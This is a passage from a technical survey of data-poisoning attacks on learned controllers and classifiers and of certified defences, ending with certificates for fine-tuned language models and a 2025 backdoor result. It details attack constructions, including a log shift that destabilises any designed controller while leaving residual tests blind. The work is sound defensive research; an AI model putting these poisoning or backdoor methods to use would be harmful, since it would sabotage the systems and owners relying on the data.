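Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker who changes recorded rewards could force any policy on a learner with a table of states. They also studied a controller that learns its quadratic cost from a log. The attacker again changes only the rewards, so the estimates of $A$ and $B$ stay correct. But here the attacker can force a target controller only if it is the best one for some permitted quadratic cost.

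For the tank, that excludes most of the stable controllers and all of the unstable ones. For any weights, the formula for $K$ gives a value between −0.5, which would remove the whole deviation in one step, and 0, which does nothing. The real loop's eigenvalue therefore stays between 0 and 0.5, so an attacker who can change only rewards can make this controller sluggish or overactive but can't destabilise it.

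The attacker can still change where the controller steers. Ma and colleagues simulated a vehicle described by its position and velocity in two dimensions. From 400 recorded steps, the learner derived a controller that drives the vehicle to the point (0, 0). The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1) and chose the target controller by solving the control problem with a cost function centred there, which guaranteed that the attack could produce that controller. The learner adopted it after the attacker altered the rewards by a vector of Euclidean length 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the clean rewards. The feedback gains were practically the same as before, and only a constant force added to the feedback had changed.

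The exact attack problem is hard to solve here because the learner must fit cost matrices that meet certain conditions. Ma and colleagues solved a stricter, convex version, so an attack even smaller than the one they found may exist.

### Small changes to the recorded signals

With access to the recorded inputs and outputs, an attacker can also mislead the designer about the machine itself. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, studied this attack on a direct method called virtual reference feedback tuning. The engineer first specifies how the finished loop should respond to commands. The method works out which command would have produced the recorded output in such a loop, then fits a controller that would have turned that command into the recorded input. With six adjustable parameters $\theta$, this is a least-squares problem:

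$$\hat\theta=(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top u',$$

where $u'$ holds the poisoned inputs and the method computes the matrix $\Phi$ from the poisoned outputs.

Russo and Proutiere's general budget limits the share of records the attacker may change and the total size of the changes. In the experiments the attacker could change every record, altering the inputs by up to 20% of their Euclidean length and the outputs by up to 5.7% of theirs. The attacker knew the design method and the data but not the machine, so it couldn't calculate whether a controller would be unstable. The attack instead maximised the design loss on the clean log. They call this a max-min attack, although, like most indiscriminate attacks, it isn't exactly zero-sum.

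For fixed outputs, the attacker's score is convex in the inputs, so at least one worst-case change to them uses the whole input budget. The outputs are harder to optimise. Russo and Proutiere optimised the outputs by following gradients through the fitted parameters, as attackers on classifiers do, and obtained a local optimum.

The attack was tested in 512 simulations of a flexible transmission, a standard test problem. When the logged inputs were random, an attacker with the largest budget made 88.9% of the control loops unstable. Halving the input budget from 20% to 10% reduced that share to 75.2%. When the attacker could change only the outputs, at most 0.2% of the loops became unstable. Engineers choose the inputs and can keep a separate copy of them, which would have blocked most of this attack. Random noise within the 20% input budget did little harm.

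The design loss was an unreliable proxy for instability. When the data came from the response to one short pulse, a larger output budget raised the loss but made instability rarer. With the input budget at 20%, the share of unstable loops fell from 47.1% to 1.6% as the output budget rose from 1% to 5.7%. The distance between parameters can also be a poor measure of an attack's effect. In another test, the attacker moved the parameters close to a target three times as large as the clean values, but the loop's response to a command barely changed.

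Varied inputs had a mixed effect. Russo and Proutiere prove an upper limit on how far an attack can move the parameters, and this limit falls as the recorded signals become more informative. At the larger output budgets, however, the random inputs led to far more unstable loops than the pulse did. A small change in the parameters can make a loop unstable, so the limit offers little assurance of stability without a measure of how close the clean controller is to instability.

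### False readings during operation

Data-driven predictive control replans at every step instead of using a fixed $K$. The controller combines pieces of the recorded log into a future trajectory that agrees with the latest measurements, then applies the first part of that plan. An attacker can therefore falsify either the recorded log or the latest measurements.

In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked the last few measurements, $y$. The attacker may add any $p$ with $\lVert p\rVert\le\rho\lVert y\rVert$, and chooses it to push the planned inputs towards a trajectory the attacker wants. They call this poisoning, but it resembles evasion, since the stored data stay clean. The mathematics is the same as for poisoning because the controller solves an optimisation problem on data that the attacker has changed.

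The exact problem is NP-hard. Yu and colleagues approximated it with a convex problem by calculating how the plan responds to a very small change in the measurements and assuming that it responds proportionally to larger ones. In a simulation of a quadrotor drone meant to fly in a circle of radius 0.3, the computed changes increased the tracking error more than ten times as much as random changes of the same size. A linear system of two masses connected by springs was less sensitive. The attacker knew all the controller's settings, and the approximation may have missed worse attacks.

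### An attack that works against every design

These attackers all had to know how the designer would turn data into a controller. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, describe one who needs to know neither that nor $A$ and $B$. This attacker leaves the inputs and each current state alone, and adds a multiple $\delta$ of the current state to each recorded next state:

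$$x'(k+1)=x(k+1)+\delta x(k).$$

By the theorem, if $\lvert\delta\rvert\ge2$, every controller that would stabilise the system described by the poisoned log destabilises the real one. The theorem assumes that the log records the full state without noise, that the inputs varied enough to identify the system, and that suitable inputs can steer it to any state.

For the proof, substitute the real dynamics into the poisoned record:

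$$x'(k+1)=(A+\delta I)x(k)+Bu(k),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The log therefore describes an apparent system with $A+\delta I$ in place of $A$, and no other linear system fits it. Let $K$ be any controller that stabilises this apparent system, and let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of the real loop, so that $(A+BK)v=\lambda v$ for some nonzero $v$. Then

$$(A+\delta I+BK)v=(\lambda+\delta)v.$$

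This makes $\lambda+\delta$ an eigenvalue of the apparent loop. That loop is stable, so $\lvert\lambda+\delta\rvert<1$, and therefore

$$\lvert\lambda\rvert\ \ge\ \lvert\delta\rvert-\lvert\lambda+\delta\rvert\ >\ 2-1=1.$$

Every eigenvalue of the real loop lies outside the stable range. The proof's only assumption about the design method is that it stabilises the system described by the data it receives, so the proof covers both direct and indirect designs.

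For the tank, $a=0.5$ and $b=1$. With $\delta=2$, the data give $a=2.5$. A designer accepts $K$ only if $2.5+K$ lies between −1 and 1, so $K$ lies between −3.5 and −1.5. The real loop's eigenvalue, $0.5+K$, then lies between −3 and −1. A designer who minimises the quadratic cost with equal weights picks $K=-2.16$, and the real loop multiplies every deviation by −1.66 at each step. In ten steps, a deviation of 1 degree grows to about 161 degrees, whereas without a controller it would shrink to a thousandth of a degree.

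| Shift $\delta$ | $a$ in the data | Accepted $K$ | Real eigenvalue | Lowest-cost $K$ | Real eigenvalue with that $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | −2 to 0 | −1.09 | −0.59 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | −3 to −1 | −2.5 to −0.5 | −1.62 | −1.12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −3.5 to −1.5 | −3 to −1 | −2.16 | −1.66 |

Digge and colleagues also prove that no smaller shift of this kind gives the same guarantee. If $\lvert\delta\rvert<2$, some controller stabilises both the apparent and the real system, though the designer might not choose it. With $\delta=1.5$, any $K$ between −1.5 and −1 would keep the tank stable, but the lowest-cost controller lies just outside that range. An attacker who knew that the designer would minimise this cost could destabilise the tank with a shift of about 1.4, almost a third smaller than the shift needed to guarantee success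 without that knowledge.

In a simulation of a chemical reactor with four states and two inputs, Digge and colleagues used a log of 15 steps and $\delta=-2$. The design software reported a stable loop, but the real loop diverged. The attack also worked when they added random measurement errors of up to 0.05.

### What a budget would rule out

The theorem doesn't limit the size of the attacker's changes, and the changes it needs are large. With $\delta=2$, the total change has twice the norm of the vector of all current states. Under a limit of 5.7% of that vector's norm, the largest output budget in the tests by Russo and Proutiere, the change would be 35 times too large. The attack also alters every transition that doesn't start at exactly zero, so any modest limit on the share of altered records would rule it out.

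Limiting only the share of the data an attacker can change would not protect the estimates, just as it didn't protect the mean of the sensor readings. Digge and colleagues point out that their attack requires large changes because it shifts all eigenvalues equally, and that an attacker who could predict which directions are closest to instability might need much smaller ones.

The simple form of the attack also leaves a contradiction that anyone comparing neighbouring entries in a continuous log would notice. The tank's first transition would now end at 2.5, while its second would still start at 0.5. This doesn't matter if the transitions come from separate experiments. For continuous logs, Digge and colleagues give a second version with the same threshold of 2, in which the recorded states form the trajectory that the apparent system would have followed from the same start with the same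 inputs.

In this version the changes can grow exponentially. If the tank starts at 1 and receives no heating, the poisoned log shows a deviation of about 930,000 after 15 steps, when the real one is practically zero. A reading that large would be outside the sensor's range. Any machine that settles on its own is protected in the same way, because if all eigenvalues of $A$ are below 1 in absolute value, all eigenvalues of $A+\delta I$ are above 1 in absolute value. The log then shows an unstable machine, and an owner who has seen the real one settle knows that something is wrong. If the real machine is unstable, the poisoned readings need not grow. With $a=1.2$ and $\delta=-2$, the log shows a stable machine with $a=-0.8$, so the owner must know beforehand that the real one doesn't settle to notice the poisoning from this log.

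### Detection from the residuals

An owner without such knowledge can fit a model to the log and check its residuals. The residual at each step is the recorded next state minus the model's prediction. In a clean log, the residuals consist mostly of random disturbances, and their statistics should match what the owner knows about those disturbances.

*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) examines several tests for detecting poisoned data. One compares the size of the residuals with the expected noise, because changes made without regard to the noise cannot reduce the expected sum of squared residuals and usually increase it. Another measures correlation between successive residuals, which arises because each false state appears in two transitions.

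A further test checks whether the recorded inputs help to predict the states. Russo considered an attacker who replaces the inputs in the log with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. Nobody could detect this from the inputs alone, but the estimate of $B$ shrinks towards zero as the log grows. In a 1,000-step example, the statistic measuring the inputs' predictive value was 0.15 for the poisoned log and 233 for the clean one.

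In Russo's simulations, a test of the residuals' size easily detected even small attacks when the attacker maximised the residuals within a limit on the size of the changes. But a log that passes the tests may still be poisoned. An attacker who took the tests into account changed the signals by no more than 5%, and the estimate of a four-state system's $A$ was still wrong by about 2 in matrix norm. That error is as large as the shift in the destabilisation theorem, although an error of that size in an arbitrary direction would not necessarily make the loop unstable.

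The tests also miss the simple form of the attack by Digge and colleagues, despite its size. Adding $\delta x(k)$ to every next state changes the least-squares estimate of $A$ by exactly $\delta I$ and leaves every residual unchanged. A limit on the size of changes and a test of residuals therefore constrain different things. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) also makes this distinction.

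### Protected sensors and fresh measurements

Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. A log that shows $a=2.5$ may be a poisoned record of the tank or a clean record of another machine. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that the owner stores the inputs and some sensors' readings safely, but an attacker can rewrite the other readings without limit. No test that uses only the log can always tell a poisoned log from a clean one, because the two can be identical. Knowing that the attacker altered only one sensor's readings doesn't help, although it can if the owner also knows how the sensors relate to the state.

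Unprotected readings add nothing to a worst-case guarantee against such an attacker, who could have falsified them to match any system that fits the protected data. An owner who wants the best guarantee should therefore design the controller from the protected data alone. The owner also cannot use the log to guarantee that an unprotected quantity, such as a pressure, will stay within a safe range. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every quantity with a hard safety limit belongs in protected storage. The result depends on the attacker being able to change unprotected readings without limit. If the attacker could change each reading only slightly, the unprotected data would still narrow down the possible systems.

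The Secure DeePC defence uses measurements taken after the controller starts, which it assumes are clean. At first it plans from the protected data only and adds a small random signal to vary the inputs. Once the inputs have varied enough, it learns from the live measurements how the unprotected quantities depend on past inputs and protected readings. It then reconstructs most of the old unprotected log, identifies what the attacker changed and switches to a controller that uses all the quantities. With one input and a planning method that uses the previous four steps, the inputs have varied enough after at most 15 steps.

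From then on, the controller performs as well as one designed with full knowledge of the machine. This requires a noise-free linear system and enough protected sensors to determine its whole state. Until the switch, the controller can't enforce limits on the unprotected quantities. The method also fails if the attacker can falsify live measurements, as in the attack on the quadrotor.

The owner could detect the attack on the tank from clean live measurements, even if none of the log were protected. With $K=-2.16$, the designer expects a deviation of 1 to become 0.34 after one step, but it becomes −1.66. If the owner compares the two values after that step, they can stop the controller before the deviation grows much further.

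## Guarantees that hold against every attack within a budget

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one, especially if the attacker designs the poison with that defence in mind. In 2023, Lu and colleagues more than doubled the damage that the same amount of poison did to deep networks, which had looked hard to poison a year earlier. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) describe the history of such defences as a game of cat and mouse.

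A certificate ends this game for a stated budget. It is a proof about a learner $A$, a training set $D$ and a budget set $B(D)$, and it usually concerns the answer to a single input $x$:

$$A(D')(x)=A(D)(x)\quad\text{for every } D'\in B(D).$$

The attacker may know everything about the learner and may use the whole budget to target a single input. Other guarantees, such as the 2017 min-max upper bound on average loss and the regret bounds for bandits, limit an average or a total instead.

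The owner only has the data that arrived, which may already contain poison. The certificate is still valid because the number of changes needed to turn one dataset into another is the same in both directions. If the data in hand is at most $r$ changes away from the clean data, an answer certified for $r$ changes is the answer the learner would have given after training on the clean data. That answer may be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the learner's answer is both correct and certified for a given budget.

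### Partition and vote

Suppose an owner splits the training data into 1,000 parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority vote. For some image, 620 models vote "cat" and 380 vote "dog". An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one model. At worst that model switches from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 240 by two. After 119 additions "cat" still has at least 501 votes against 499, but the 120th could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe against any $r$ insertions or deletions with

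$$2r<n_1-n_2.$$

This method, from Levine and Feizi, requires each example's part to depend on that example alone. If the owner assigned examples to parts in turn by their position in a list, one insertion at the top would move all the others to different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore compute the part from the example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. They also sort each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model. Altering an example may move it from one part to another, changing both, which reduces the guarantee above from 119 additions to 59 alterations.

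Splitting the training set lowers accuracy because each model sees so little data. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts of about 1,000 images, the individual models averaged 56.4% accuracy and their vote reached 70.2%, whereas ordinary classifiers trained on the whole set reach about 95%. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the budget at which half the test images could be certified fell from nine changes to five. Adding parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of parts, but makes each model less accurate.

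If the attacker can change only labels, the owner can trust the images and let all the models share features learned from the full set of images without labels. The owner also assigns images to parts without looking at their labels, so each flipped label affects only one part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flips and kept a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

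*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no learner with $N$ examples can withstand more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The data can be split into $N/n$ parts that are each large enough to learn from, so if the conjecture holds, partition and vote is close to the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

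A small dataset can't be split into many useful parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* gives the example of a citation network with seven classes of papers, where splitting the data into 281 parts would leave an average of four labels in each. Even with only 80 parts, the vote's accuracy was close to 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on the undivided data. To address this, the paper has each model predict more labels from the few in its own part, then train on its most confident predictions. The proof still holds because a false label still affects only one model.

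### Getting more from the votes

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) puts each example into several overlapping parts of the training set, which improves the guarantee but requires more models. Rezaei and colleagues needed 47.3 hours to train 16 times as many models on CIFAR-10, compared with about three hours for the original method.

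Their own improvement adds a second round of voting. Suppose that 40 of 100 models vote "cat", 35 vote "dog" and the other 25 split their votes among eight more classes. The lead of five protects against only two changes. In a run-off, all 100 models vote for either "cat" or "dog". If 20 of the 25 choose "cat", it wins by 60 to 40, which protects against nine changes. The proof must also rule out attacks on the first round that keep "cat" out of the run-off or replace "dog" with a class that would do better against "cat". In this example, those attacks need more than nine changes.

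Rezaei and colleagues trained 32 models on each of 50 parts and added the run-off, which certified 51.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images against 18 changes, twice the budget of the original method. With overlapping parts and the same number of models, the certified share was 26.6%.

These certificates also cover backdoors. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee applies to inputs with the trigger just as it does to any others. The attack can then succeed only if the trigger would also fool a model trained on clean data.

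Wang and Feizi also shortened training by using narrower networks for smaller parts. On 1.28 million small images, training 16 such networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 test images took longer, at 78 seconds instead of 14. But 16 models can certify at most eight changes, or 0.0006% of the training images.

### How many flips does each model withstand?

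Counting votes this way assumes that changing a single example can make a model give any answer the attacker wants. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many label flips each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. An attacker has to change three votes to force a tie, so the plain count certifies the result against two flips. If it takes 50 flips to change each model's vote, the result is certified against 149 flips.

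The calculation is easiest for a heavily regularised support vector machine with two classes. Each training label then adds a fixed amount to the score of the test input, and the attack that needs the fewest flips targets the labels that contribute most. Another test on CIFAR-10 used a regression model and split the training set into parts. Among correctly classified images, the median number of certified flips was 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. Levine and Feizi had certified 392 flips with 1,000 parts and a different classifier, so the result does not show that few parts are best in general. A single support vector machine, trained without a partition, still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

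These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like the simpler models in the calculation. For real networks, they are approximations that become more accurate as the networks get wider.

### Random noise in the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect labels by adding noise to them. Imagine that the owner reverses each label with probability $q$, trains a model, records its answer to an input and repeats this many times. The final answer is the most frequent one. An attacker who flips a few labels beforehand hardly changes the mixture of noisy label sets, so a clear winner remains the winner. If the winning answer has probability $p$, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that it is safe against

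$$r\le\frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

flips. With $p=0.99$, a noise level of $q=0.1$ certifies none, while $q=0.4$ certifies 19. But at $q=0.4$ the labels are close to random, so few answers would still win 99% of the time.

The owner doesn't have to train all these models. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score is a weighted sum of the labels, which lets them calculate a limit on $p$ directly. On most of their datasets, this takes about as long as ordinary classification. The features must come from other data or from the unlabeled inputs, because features learned from poisoned labels could be poor.

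On the 1,800 images of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an undefended model's prediction for more than 99% of test images with at most 23 label flips per image. The defended classifier labeled 81.3% of test images correctly and certified those predictions against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, it certified half the images against 175 flips. On the task of telling the digit 1 from 7, its accuracy on clean data was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended model.

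For the same two digits, Levine and Feizi later certified 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The figure is probably this high only because the images can be separated into two groups without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each group represents.

### Limiting the influence of every example

Differential privacy limits how much a learner's output can reveal about any one record, and therefore how much one poisoned record can affect that output. A randomised learner satisfies it with parameter $\alpha$ if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\alpha$. After $k$ changes, the factor is at most $e^{k\alpha}$.

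Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the attacker wants an outcome that has a probability of 1% on clean data. Ten changes can raise this probability to at most 2.7%, and it stays below one half for up to 39 changes. Beyond 46 changes, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. With $\alpha=1$, the probability is guaranteed to stay below one half only for up to three changes.

To train a neural network this way, the learner usually caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step. A smaller $\alpha$ requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee covers every kind of outcome, including backdoors, but it applies to probabilities over many possible training runs. To certify a particular answer, the owner has to estimate how often the learner would give it, which may require training many models.

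### A mean that withstands poison

The owner of the sensors can get a certificate by trimming. After the attacker has added five readings, the owner sorts all 105, drops the five highest and the five lowest, and averages the other 95. Even if the false readings are 1,000 each, the result is at most 48/95, or 0.505. The plain mean could reach 0.524 even if the false readings were limited to the range 0 to 1. For the certificate to hold, the owner must know that at most five readings are false.

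For less regular data, if the genuine values have variance at most $\sigma^2$, no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose that either all genuine values are 0, or a share $\varepsilon$ of them equals $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the rest are 0. An attacker who replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the data can make the first case look like the second. The true means differ by $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, so any estimate is wrong by at least half that amount in at least one of the two cases. Four times as much poison therefore doubles the unavoidable error. For bell-shaped data, where extreme values are much rarer, the error can be nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

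Trimming works less well with many features, because small errors in each of $d$ features can combine into a total error that grows with $\sqrt d$. In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai and colleagues, found efficient methods that largely avoid this growth. Diakonikolas's group used the fact that poison that shifts the mean also increases the variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points lies at distance $s$ in some direction, it shifts the mean by about $\varepsilon s$ and adds about $\varepsilon s^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the owner removes outlying points until no direction has excess variance above $\sigma^2$, then $s$ is at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the shift is at most about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of features.

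These guarantees depend on assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, such as a known bound on its variance. Partition and vote needs no such assumption, but it certifies only that the attack doesn't change an answer, while a robust mean is provably close to the true mean.

### Solving the attacker's problem exactly

Solving the attacker's problem exactly can also provide a certificate for an ordinary learner. Sosnin and colleagues did this for small datasets using mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They write every training step as equations that link the data, the current parameters and the next parameters. On/off variables record which examples the attacker changed and which examples contribute to the hinge loss.

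The solver then computes lower and upper bounds on the worst possible damage and narrows the gap between them. Every attack it finds gives a lower bound. The certificate is exact when the two bounds are equal.

The method doesn't change training, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. It is hard to scale because its equations multiply unknown data by unknown parameters at every training step. All the models in the experiments were single linear layers, and one was trained on 80 flower examples for only 16 steps. Faster methods, which bound the effect of poison one step at a time, certified none of the test accuracy in the same settings. The proof also holds for only one random seed and one order of the data.

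Gupta and colleagues computed lower limits on the number of label flips an attacker needs. These limits hold however the learner trains, as long as it makes no training errors. A learner that tolerates some errors may give the attacker's answer after fewer flips.

### Policies learned from a log

*COPA* (2022) extends voting to reinforcement learning from recorded data. The owner divides the trajectories among several learners, and the resulting policies vote on each action. COPA offers three ways to combine the votes, and for each it can certify the action in a given state and a lower bound on the total reward.

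Suppose that 100 policies control the two-state machine, where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. In state A, 80 vote to stay, and in state B, 55 do. An attacker who can add ten trajectories can change the action only in B. At worst, a machine that starts in B moves to A for no reward and then stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted reward is 9 instead of 10, so the owner can certify a reward of at least 9.

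In larger problems, the owner has to follow every sequence of actions the attacker could cause, and the number of sequences can grow quickly. The calculation also needs a description of the environment that the attacker hasn't falsified.

### Are the certified budgets too small to matter?

| Method | Attacker's changes | Certified result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote, CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | Half the images, 9 changes (0.02% of the data) | Clean accuracy of 70.2%, 50 models |
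| The same with a run-off | Insertions and deletions | 51.8% of images, 18 changes (0.04%) | 1,600 models |
| Partition and vote, CIFAR-10 | Label flips | Half the images, 392 flips (0.8%) | 1,000 models, trusted images |
| Random label noise, CIFAR-10 | Label flips | Half the images, 175 flips (0.35%) | Linear classifier on fixed features |
| Mixed-integer programming, 100 artificial points | Label flips | Exact worst case up to 5 flips (5%) | Up to an hour for a linear model |

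Most of these budgets are far below the 1 to 3% of the data that researchers often allow an attacker, and the datasets are small. Defenders of certificates reply that the guarantees are pessimistic by design, because a proof has to allow for a single poisoned example that takes over a whole model, and real examples rarely have that much power. The difference between the worst case and real examples can be large. Counting votes alone can never certify more than five flips with ten models, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 by examining the models as well.

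Some certificates are less pessimistic. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier, the number of label flips they needed was reasonably close to the number they had certified. Even when a proof is pessimistic, it gives an owner no assurance beyond the certified budget, where the owner must again rely on the failure of known attacks. Pessimism is therefore a reason to work on tighter proofs, but the present guarantees are still insufficient for an owner who expects 1% of the training data to be poisoned.

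### Certificates for language models

Changing one token in a language model's answer can change every token after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models in an ensemble vote on each token before any of them generates the next. The smallest certificate for any token then holds for the whole answer.

They also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, and this guarantee often holds against a much larger budget. Suppose 1,000 models cast 400, 350 and 250 votes for three different tokens. An attacker can make the runner-up win by changing 26 votes, but has to change 251 to make a token with no votes win outright.

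In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker needed at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, the ensemble took 150 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

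The guarantees were weaker for models trained on human preferences, with the data split into only 20 parts. Even run-off voting guaranteed that nine changes could not alter the first token for only 42 to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. In practice, the ensembles resisted much larger attacks. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons, far more than they could certify against, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.7% on ensembles.

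These guarantees cover only the data used after pretraining. A backdoor in the original model would be in every copy, and the copies could all vote for the attacker's answer. No comparable certificate appears to exist for the pretraining of a large language model. To withstand the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the 2025 experiments, partition and vote would need about 500 separately pretrained models. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in those experiments among them would give each about 520 million. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.
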